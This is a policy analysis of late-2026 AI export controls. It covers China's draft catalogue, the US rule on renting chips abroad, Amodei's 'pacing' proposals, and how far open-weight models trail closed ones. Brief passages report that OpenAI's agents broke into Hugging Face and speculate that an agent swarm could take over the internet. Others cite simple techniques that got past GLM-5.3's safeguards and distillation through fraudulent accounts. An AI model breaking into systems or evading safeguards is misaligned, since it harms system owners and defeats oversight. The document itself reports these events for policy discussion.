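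Two items directly concern offensive cyber ability. The draft would prohibit the export of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology", where mutation means changing malicious code, typically so that security software no longer recognises it. The draft would restrict "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology", which a company could still sell abroad with a licence.

The difference between the items makes sense because defenders need to find flaws as much as attackers do, while only attackers have much use for software that mass-produces malicious code. Anthropic made a similar distinction when it decided which requests Fable 5 should refuse. Since 2021, China has barred people from giving details of an unpublished flaw to anyone abroad except the maker of the affected product. The draft would extend this policy to tools that find flaws.

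How the two items apply to a general model is less clear. If a Chinese company trained one as good at hacking as Claude Mythos Preview, officials would have to decide whether the whole model was "malicious code generation technology", which would be banned from export, or merely a large model that could write malicious code when asked, which would need a licence. The spokesperson also described the banned technology in two ways, calling it "AI-driven" when listing the prohibited technologies but "autonomously driven" by AI when giving the reasons for the ban. The second description could exclude a tool that only helps a human programmer.

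### AI that does AI research

None of the items the ministry has named is about models that do AI research. The draft does cover know-how for training and running large models, so a company would need to check the catalogue before teaching a foreign partner how it trains its own models. But this part of the draft concerns what Chinese engineers know, and would apply whether or not any model had ever helped with research. A model that was outstanding at improving other models would need a licence only if it met one of the tests for size, compute or rank.

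Other Chinese officials had raised the subject a month before, in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 is a national cybersecurity standards committee that works under the guidance of China's internet regulator. It observes that AI already shows signs of accelerating itself through recursive self-improvement, and asks whether the technology's speed and direction might escape human foresight and control. But a country worried about losing control of AI has no special reason to think that the danger lies in exports. Neither China nor the United States has yet restricted a model because it could help a rival build a better one.

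### Why installing a model abroad is an export and using it online is not

The ministry's spokesperson said officials would count a transfer as an export if it moves restricted technology from inside China to outside it, according to *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, a report by 谢 and 黄 (2026) for the state news agency Xinhua. A company that installs a restricted model on a customer's machines in Jakarta sends the weights there, so it needs a licence. If the customer uses the model through a website, an app or a programming interface, the weights stay in China and the company doesn't need one.

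If the Chinese company installs the model on its own cloud abroad, it can get an automatic licence. The weights do cross the border, but the company still controls the machines, and the spokesperson called the risk relatively manageable. The spokesperson also exempted lightweight versions that run on a user's own device. This exemption is harder to reconcile with the general principle, because someone with a model on their phone has a copy of it. Officials presumably think a version small enough for a phone contains little of what makes the full model worth protecting.

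The American letter of 12 June went much further than the Chinese draft because it also covered online use. Under the draft, the Canadian customer in Toronto who lost access to Fable 5 could use a restricted Chinese model online without anyone applying for a licence. The French engineer at the company's headquarters would probably also face fewer restrictions, since none of the three situations on the registration list involves a foreigner working with the technology inside China. The Chinese approach is close to the American position before June.

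The Chinese line is easier to apply, because a company knows where it has sent its weights even if it cannot tell which of its users are foreign. Like the January 2025 rule, it does not address customers who misuse a model online. The spokesperson mentioned only models on the restricted list when exempting online use, so it is unclear whether foreigners could use a model trained on China's core data.

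### Beijing's reasons

The spokesperson gave safety as the main reason for controlling AI and said the aim was to keep it under human control. The spokesperson also said that malicious-code technology could be used against critical infrastructure, the defence industry or government systems, and that it could harm China and the rest of the world if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it. In its June letter, Washington had named foreign military intelligence services as the danger. Beijing said its measure was routine, in line with what other major economies do, and not aimed at any country.

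This is a good reason for the item on malicious code, but it doesn't explain most of the others well. The same announcement would ban exports of the technology for making perovskite solar modules and restrict exports of the engineering for polysilicon production lines that make at least 30,000 tonnes a year. A polysilicon line can't be used to attack a power grid. Like two-trillion-parameter models, these are technologies that China is good at and foreign competitors want.

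State media were fairly open about the aim of protecting core technologies. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cited Chinese analysts who wanted to prevent "the outflow of core technologies", now that China exports advanced technology as well as importing it. China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026) likewise mentioned protecting core technologies alongside national security.

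The draft would do little to hold back the United States. The best American models are ahead of the Chinese ones, so an American laboratory loses little if it cannot buy Chinese weights. The Advantage premise (that the model can do something important that other tools cannot) therefore mostly fails, though it may hold for know-how. Chinese engineers have had to train good models with fewer and worse chips than their American competitors, and a foreign company might well pay to learn how.

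### Bargaining power and keeping companies at home

Outside China, AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) described the draft as Beijing's latest step to limit transfers of tools it considers vital to its security and its competition with Washington. On this reading, Beijing can use the catalogue partly for bargaining. There is a precedent from August 2020, when China added recommendation algorithms to the same catalogue while the Trump administration was pressing the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the most valuable part of the app.

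The exceptions could also serve as rewards. The spokesperson promised more help with exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, when they need the technology for training and joint projects. A government choosing between American and Chinese AI might take that into account, especially if it had lost access to Fable 5 overnight. But the public text doesn't link the controls to any American concession, so the bargaining motive remains an inference from timing and precedent.

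Another explanation is that Beijing wants to know what its companies are doing abroad and to keep the best of them Chinese. The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry* (2026) noted that developers like DeepSeek and Alibaba could keep expanding globally while Beijing gained more oversight. Officials held talks with Chinese developers in the summer of 2026, and the ministry says it listened to the leading companies before it published the draft. The exceptions suit these companies, since automatic licences would cover Chinese companies that build and run their own computing centres abroad, have their chips manufactured there or do joint research with foreign resources. American controls have made it hard for them to get enough computing power at home, and a stricter Chinese rule would have made the shortage worse.

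The best evidence for this explanation is the case of Manus, a start-up whose AI agent became famous in early 2025. Its founders built the company in China and then moved it to Singapore. At the end of 2025, the American company Meta announced that it was buying Manus. The Chinese government reviewed the purchase and ordered the companies to unwind it. Manus had not trained its own frontier model, and its agent relied on other companies' models, including Anthropic's, so the tests for large models would not have covered it. Meta wanted the product, the engineers and their knowledge of how to make an agent work.

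The new registration duty closely fits such a deal because it applies when Chinese technology comes under foreign ownership or control, even if no files cross the border. The draft also adds agents to the catalogue. Beijing could already act against the Manus purchase without either provision, but the draft would let officials learn of the next such sale before it closed. Stopping a sale at that stage is much easier than reversing it after the staff have moved and the buyer has seen the code.

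However, a control meant to keep talent in China could lead some founders to leave earlier. If technology developed in China is hard to sell, an ambitious engineer has a reason to start a company in Singapore or California instead.

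## The November 2026 rule on renting American chips from abroad

Chinese AI companies that cannot get enough advanced chips at home have been renting them in other countries. A month after China published its draft catalogue, the United States moved to stop this. Under a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), in force since 19 November 2026, anyone sending advanced American chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if the centre will supply a significant amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The rule restricts access to the computing power needed to train a competitor to Fable 5.2, but it does not restrict finished models, so foreigners can use Fable 5.2 itself as before.

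### How the rule works

A company headquartered in China already needed a licence to receive these chips anywhere in the world. But a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them to the Chinese one over the internet, because BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

The rule regulates the shipment of the chips, and BIS still does not call the rental an export. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The law firm Wiley concluded in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS had narrowed its old position without abandoning it.

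"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the threshold is equivalent to:

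12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If these chips ran at 40 per cent of their theoretical speed, they would need about ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the figure in both the January 2025 rule and China's draft. BIS's threshold is therefore far below what a company needs to train a frontier model. The low threshold makes the rule harder to evade, but the rule will also affect many customers who don't plan to train such a model.

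Data centres count as one if their operators have networked them to share work, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the threshold by renting 700 chips in each of ten connected buildings. The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. An operator in Malaysia that bought chips to serve local banks needs a licence to rent them to a Chinese laboratory. BIS treats the rental as a transfer within a foreign country, which its regulations define as a change in an item's end use or end user. This has a stronger legal basis than the June letter had, because the operator actually holds a controlled item.

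Operators that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements open to dispute.

BIS will decide applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal. The government can still let Chinese companies rent chips and can choose how many and from whom. The rule also appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia, since those chips have never left the United States.

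A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS thinks chips are more likely than usual to be diverted from these countries. The technology analyst Michael Parekh, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Malaysian data centres had become a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies (Parekh, 2026, *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*). He added that Washington had knowingly chosen most of the arrangements it was now ending.

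Companies based in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter reports the shipment. Amazon could equip a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, while a Malaysian competitor would need one. Amazon would still need a licence if it planned to serve Chinese customers above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. Singapore and Brazil may well see this as another reason not to depend on American technology.

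The licence requirement for serving Chinese companies does not cover commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. BIS reasoned that they "do not pose the same national security threat". This exempts a large and mostly harmless business, but a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model, so data-centre operators will have to find out what their customers are running, which they do not normally do.

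### The reasons BIS gave

BIS writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of AI because an executive order changed the term. The rule's stated aim is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to use American chips "to train advanced SI models". BIS is also concerned that running such models could support military and intelligence work.

BIS's examples include "coordinated cyber-espionage and targeted cyber-disruption", along with weapons of mass destruction, disinformation and "algorithmic theft". As in January 2025, BIS gave no measurement of any model's hacking ability. The rule's summary and background do not mention the possibility that a model could do AI research, although the rule restricts the chips such research would need.

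The Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote and directed the rule, according to BIS's press release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quoted a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." A possible explanation appears in *Recursive Self-Denial*, published by the research firm Rhodium Group on 2 December. Commerce had reportedly paused an investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of supplying American computing power to Chinese customers, after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. On 23 November Commerce put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its list of restricted entities.

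Publishing this rule was a better procedure than sending the private letter to Anthropic, and it suggests that Commerce can act quickly without secrecy. The rule took effect the day it was published, but it applies to every company, states its threshold, and is open to public comment until 19 January 2027.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down while keeping chips from China

Much of the argument about chips now depends on recursive self-improvement. Rhodium Group thinks the fundamental question is whether a system that builds its successors without people would give the leading country a decisive advantage or have gradual effects. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for urgency in two essays.

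Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. This is a stronger claim than Anthropic's own estimate in August, which put the acceleration at less than a doubling. He was also worried that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. He thought a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

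Amodei proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Companies and governments in democracies would then agree on limits to the pace of progress, and would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as anyone could verify compliance.

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarises Amodei's essay as arguing that democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese projects. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", so he wants to maintain export controls while seeking cooperation on safety. On this view, withholding chips from China is partly a safety measure, because a longer lead gives American laboratories more time to be careful. That works only if they use the time for safety rather than just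 to extend the lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on 30 November, eleven days after the chip rule took effect. It proposed principles for a law, including a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. After a developer produced a significantly more capable model, nobody would be allowed to use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

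Anthropic adopted a shorter version on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making later models more capable. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that safety and security work is exempt. Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January, a delay of six weeks or more. Amodei pointed out that American laboratories are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so this delay could use up an eighth to a quarter of the lead.

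Amodei remained firm on China, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" and backing three bills on chip controls, which *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) names as Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. But he no longer favours limiting the computing power that American companies use for research, so they could go on buying as many chips as they liked. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) reported that he would rather block models that reach certain levels of ability without matching safeguards.

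Some readers thought the 14-day wait was absurdly short. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calculated that if there were six more generations of models between full self-improvement and the loss of human control, the waits would add only 84 days in total (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

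The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would have more effect. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 at intervals of 84 and 69 days. If each had counted as a significant advance, and training had finished at similar intervals, a 90-day wait would have lasted until after the next model was ready, so Anthropic would always have been doing its research with the previous model. The slowdown would depend on how much better each new model is at research.

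During a wait of that length, the developer might also sell access to a model that the law still barred it from using in its own research. A laboratory in Shanghai that got an account could then use the model for research first, and an American agency would have trouble stopping it. Amodei's speed limit would therefore give the United States a stronger reason than it has now to keep a finished model from foreign AI laboratories, at least until the wait was over. Anthropic already blocks its products in China, and it has paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards improve.

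Amodei's position suits his company. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that the concern might be genuine but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Bauschard objects to the part about China. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead without showing how a better model would lead to military domination, since weapons such as drones still have to be built. Bauschard also warns that Beijing could respond to an overwhelming American lead by acting against Taiwan while it still had the chance. This is a real risk of succeeding with export controls, and supporters seldom consider it.

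### Huang's argument for keeping China dependent

Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, is the best-known opponent of tighter chip controls. According to Rhodium Group, he and others who share his view regard AI that improves AI as another normal step in development. They argue that controls push China to make its own chips sooner, and that the United States gives up the leverage it would have if China depended on American chips.

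Some of the evidence supports him. The Cipher Brief reported that Chinese companies denied the best hardware had found ways to make progress with less. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) used an economic model to argue that losing Chinese customers would cut American chipmakers' revenue and so their spending on research. This matters less if Nvidia can sell the same chips to someone else.

The weakness in Huang's case is that China's own chips are still far behind. The Council on Foreign Relations made the deliberately generous assumption that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's output would fall from about 4 per cent of Nvidia's to 2 per cent, because Nvidia's would grow faster. David Feith of the Hudson Institute estimated that Nvidia's best chips were five to eight times as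 powerful as Huawei's, and thought the gap could reach 17 times by 2027.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips. Huang also lost credibility in the first week of December, when he told two House committees that Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, after earlier denials. Senators of both parties then said they did not believe him, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Jensen in DC, AI Pacing 2.0, AI vs Encryption & More*. The diversion also matters for his argument, because the United States gets no leverage from chips it does not know China has.

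The chip analyst Dylan Patel, whom ICLE quotes, expects the restrictions to help China win in the long run unless AI "does something in the short-term". China may not have time to build a chip industry that makes up for the controls if self-improving AI arrives within two or three years, but it probably will have time if AI develops gradually over two decades.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group compared the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. It estimated how the ratio would change under two American policies.

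In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the limits on renting, stop smuggling, and withdraw the licences that now let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Rhodium then varied how quickly China increases its own chip production:

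| American policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly | Lead in 2030 if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the 2027 lead from 6 times to 12 times, because China would still depend heavily on foreign chips and could not replace them in a year. The earlier estimate by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) supports this. If rentals raised China's supply by at least 60 per cent, they made up at least 37 per cent of the total (0.6 ÷ 1.6), and a fully enforced rule would remove most of that share.

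The range for 2030 looks so wide partly because the lead is expressed as a ratio. A lead of 17 times means that China has about 6 per cent as much computing power as the United States, a lead of 5 times means 20 per cent, and a lead of 3 times means 33 per cent. If the American total is the same in every case, strict enforcement lowers China's percentage by roughly 13 or 14 points whether Chinese production grows slowly or quickly. Fast production raises it by about the same amount. A change of that size affects the ratio much more when China has very little computing power to begin with.

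These figures also allow a rough test of Huang's claim. The lead is 5 times both under a transactional policy with slow Chinese production and under strict enforcement with fast production. So if strict enforcement were the reason Chinese production grew quickly instead of slowly, it would not have widened the lead by 2030. If it sped production up by less than that, the lead would still be larger than under the transactional policy. Rhodium expects Beijing to pursue self-reliance even if American policy stays muddled, which suggests that controls are not the main cause. But the estimates stop in 2030, and Huang's argument is mostly about later years.

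The November rule fits either scenario. Rhodium thinks the government must close off smuggling and unregulated renting in both, since it cannot sell access to something that China gets anyway. With case-by-case licences, officials could refuse nearly everyone or approve a few large deals. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddled policy between the two scenarios, because Trump's advisers disagree and the administration fears Chinese retaliation.

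Export controls also affect only China's side of the ratio between American and Chinese computing power. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes them as half of a strategy, with the other half being to build more computing power in the United States and allied countries. Doubling the American total would double the ratio if China's total stayed the same.

### Chips that do research

When people do the research, an AI laboratory uses chips mainly to train models and run experiments. A country with few chips can partly make up for the shortage with more or better engineers. If models can do the research, they need chips to run, so a country with few chips is also short of researchers.

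A toy calculation shows how much difference this could make. Suppose that labour and experiments matter equally, so that:

research effort = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Suppose also that the two countries have equally good models and the same number of human researchers. While people do the work, a country with 17 times the computing power has √17, or about 4 times, the research effort. Once models do the work, labour grows with the number of chips too, so the advantage becomes √(17 × 17), which is 17. Applied to Rhodium's figures for 2030, the formula gives:

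| Lead in computing power | Advantage in research effort if people do the work | Advantage if models do it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.7 times | 3 times |
| 5 times | 2.2 times | 5 times |
| 17 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |

The choice of policy therefore matters much more in the last column. With slow Chinese production, strict enforcement raises the American advantage from 2.2 to 4.1 times if people do the research and from 5 to 17 times if models do.

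The square root is an invented assumption. Seventeen times the effort would produce less than 17 times the progress, because improvements get harder to find and followers learn from the leader. Neither country would devote all its chips to research, because companies need most of them to serve customers. For now, the real position is much closer to the middle column, and it shifts somewhat to the right as models take over more of the work.

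Still, the direction of the effect is fairly clear, and it makes the case for restricting chips stronger than the case for restricting finished models. A rival that is refused an American model can use a slightly worse one of its own for research, but it needs chips to run that model. Amodei's belief that self-improvement is near is therefore consistent with his support for chip controls, whatever one thinks of his commercial interests.

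The rule addresses this danger less well than the one BIS described. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working closely together, which is hard to arrange across separate buildings. A team of AI agents doing research is easier to split up, because each agent can run its own small experiments. A Chinese laboratory could rent 700 H100s in each of twenty unconnected data centres, staying below the threshold at each, and have 14,000 chips for research. To prevent this, BIS would have to count all the chips a customer rents across all operators.

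## Whether withholding a model works when similar ones exist

A Chinese laboratory with enough chips can download a very good model for free and run it on them. This is a problem for the premise called Denial, which is that withholding an American model denies a rival its benefits or at least delays them. On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the United States lifted its controls on Fable 5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, and it published the weights later that month. Fortune (2026) said that analysts had not expected China to produce a model as powerful as Fable 5 until early 2027, and that the surprise could lead to either looser or harsher controls.

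### Foreign availability and the encryption precedent

Export officials use the term "foreign availability" for whether a country denied an item can get an equivalent elsewhere. Under American regulations, an item has foreign availability when a foreign supplier offers something of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Quantity matters for machine tools because a factory that makes fifty a year cannot replace a supplier of five thousand. Anyone with one copy of a model's weights can make more, so the argument about AI models is almost entirely about quality.

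The best-known precedent is encryption, which the United States controlled as a munition in the 1990s. Companies generally sold foreigners versions with keys too short to resist a determined attacker. Federal authorities investigated Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption program. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (Cody, 2026) recounts that by 1996 the Clinton administration had moved most commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's controls because nobody could stop published mathematics from spreading. In January 2000 Commerce allowed companies to export most retail encryption products of any strength to nearly every country after a technical review.

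Cody thinks controls on AI models will fail because anyone who has a copy of a trained model can quickly send the file to someone else, whereas chips are physical goods that come from a few manufacturers.

He is right about copying, but encryption was much easier to produce. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published paper, so almost any country could supply one. Training a model near the frontier takes thousands of advanced chips, and only a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, publish the weights of such models. Encryption also stayed useful for longer. A strong program from 1995 still protected data in 2000, whereas a model that leads in January may be mediocre by December. A downloadable model's value as a substitute therefore depends on how far behind it is.

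### The gap in months

Testers estimate how far an open-weight model trails closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that scored about the same and counting the months between the two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did this for GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI tested the model on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on simulated networks. The US government's testing body, CAISI, compared the same model with American ones. Epoch AI combines many tests into two indices, one for general ability and one for hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied the hacking index to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

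| Tester | Ability | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI | General, January to May 2026 | The best available | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

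The best open models therefore trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months. The figure for hacking is more recent than the one for general ability, which Epoch AI last measured in May. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the general gap at about three months, so open models have not been catching up steadily.

None of the three testers appears to have published an estimate of the gap on AI research tasks. Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training technique used only American models. This lack of evidence is a serious problem, because a government that wanted to withhold a model for its research ability would have to guess how good the free alternative was.

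Estimates of how far open models lag also depend on the test. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, sometimes without meaning to, so the private benchmarks probably give the more accurate estimate.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* in October that the best open model matched closed ones "from 6-7 months ago". That wording suggests counting back from October to March or April, and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. If so, anyone can now download a model about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic thought too dangerous to release. Counting back from GLM-5.3's launch in August instead gives January or February, when the best closed models were much weaker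 at hacking.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot's models have improved quickly. In November 2025 CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model so far, though behind the leading American ones. By June a later version, Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws that Fable 5 had found in the disputed jailbreak. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Kimi K3 about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The blogger scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that Opus 4.8 was then only 49 days old, but warned readers not to take the comparison at face value.

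Kimi K3's performance is uneven. It took first place in a test of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). But The Decoder reports that it got only about 39 per cent on Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, where some American models approach 90 per cent. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put it at least four months behind overall and probably six.

Kimi K3's results in hacking were worse. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average on The Last Ones, the simulated company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, it never gained the ability to run its own commands, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 attempts on average. The testers called their results preliminary, and they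 based their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability on that one exploit test.

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts. If each attempt independently has a one in ten chance of success, ten attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9^10). Failed attempts matter little in a simulation, but against a real company they might alert the security staff. Open models can also be cheap to run. AISI estimated that a long attempt cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, against $85 with the Claude models it used for comparison.

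Kimi K3's weak hacking results soon stopped being representative of open models in general. On 14 August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI's results support Anthropic's view of the model's ability. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that, in a controlled test, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six versions of Firefox at about $1,000 each.

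GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, so it can run on far fewer chips. The size test in China's draft catalogue would not cover it.

### What controls can reach once the weights are public

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer watch for misuse, block requests or ban users. Before publishing a model, developers can train it to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. AISI therefore calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous abilities.

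Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model. The delay was voluntary and gave defenders a much shorter head start than Anthropic's.

American export law can do very little at this stage. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cannot use licensing to stop a Chinese company from posting its own model on the internet, and its rules generally do not control published technology. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, meaning stages at which someone can still refuse to supply what the next stage needs.

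The obvious things to restrict are those developers need before a model is published. Chips are the best candidate because, as Bogaart and colleagues report, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Training data may be another. American companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor build specialised data for AI laboratories, and *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that such data is reaching Chinese developers. In Dagher's view, existing law would let policymakers stop the sales. But a data set is as easy to copy as a model, so a control would help only with data that Chinese laboratories do not already have.

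In July 2026 American officials considered measures aimed at Chinese developers and their customers. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, thought the administration was certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which requires exporters to get a licence before supplying listed organisations. Listing a company could make its next model harder to train, but it would not affect anyone who had already downloaded the current one. Dagher reports that the White House also weighed a ban on American businesses using Chinese models. Such a ban might protect those businesses' data or American developers' sales, but hackers in other countries could still use Kimi K3.

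### Whether China's best models will stay downloadable

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* (2026) that China's most powerful models are unlikely to stay freely downloadable. In the summer he had written that China had "caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The two claims fit together because a company with one of the best models in the world gives up more by publishing it.

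There are some signs that China may also withhold its models. Anthropic observed in May that Chinese laboratories seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves, and Beijing's draft controls of October would require a licence to send some private models abroad.

But Chinese companies also gain from publishing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use of Chinese models leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. Luong thinks this openness helps China innovate close to the frontier despite its shortage of computing power. Moonshot and Z.ai published their strongest models after Anthropic said the trend was away from publishing. The October draft would give automatic licences to developers who publish.

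If Fedasiuk is right, withholding American models would work better against criminals and against states such as North Korea that cannot build their own. It would not work better against China, the rival American officials mention most, because a Chinese intelligence service can get a Chinese company's model even if the company doesn't publish it. Western testers would also find it harder to measure how far China lagged.

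### Distillation

A laboratory can use an existing model to help research a new one, or train the new one on the existing model's answers, which is called distillation. Neither requires a copy of the weights, so a foreign laboratory with remote access can do both.

In *2028* (May 2026), Anthropic alleged that laboratories in China used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities at a fraction of the cost, a practice known as distillation. It also said that the laboratories used American models to speed up their own research. Anthropic called this industrial espionage and noted that OpenAI, Google and an industry body had condemned distillation too.

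Anthropic included no reply from the laboratories it accused. To support its accusation, it cited an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that called distillation a "back door" Chinese laboratories depend on, and a former ByteDance researcher who described it as a shortcut. Mowshowitz thinks Kimi K3 is "somewhat distilled". Luong's account of Chinese innovation suggests a different explanation for the short gap, and Anthropic itself credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent. It is unclear how much distillation contributes, since only the laboratories know what they trained on.

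The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain why Kimi K3 was so much worse at hacking than at other work. This would make sense if Moonshot had trained it on answers from the public versions of American models, because their safeguards block many hacking requests. Distillation doesn't explain the hacking skills of GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released only a month later, unless Z.ai got those skills from another source.

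Policymakers have proposed several responses:

- The White House's science office published a memo on distillation, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill against it.
- Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal, and wants companies to share information about them with each other and the government.
- Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute asked a House committee for an anti-distillation task force and security standards for laboratories, according to AEI.
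- Some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation, which Tech Policy Press reports set off an industry campaign in defence of open models.

Anthropic's request for a clarification suggests that the law is unsettled. A company that breaks its supplier's terms of service has broken a contract, which is very different from espionage. The retaliation proposal is the weakest of the four because it would punish everyone who uses the models without making the American models any less exposed.

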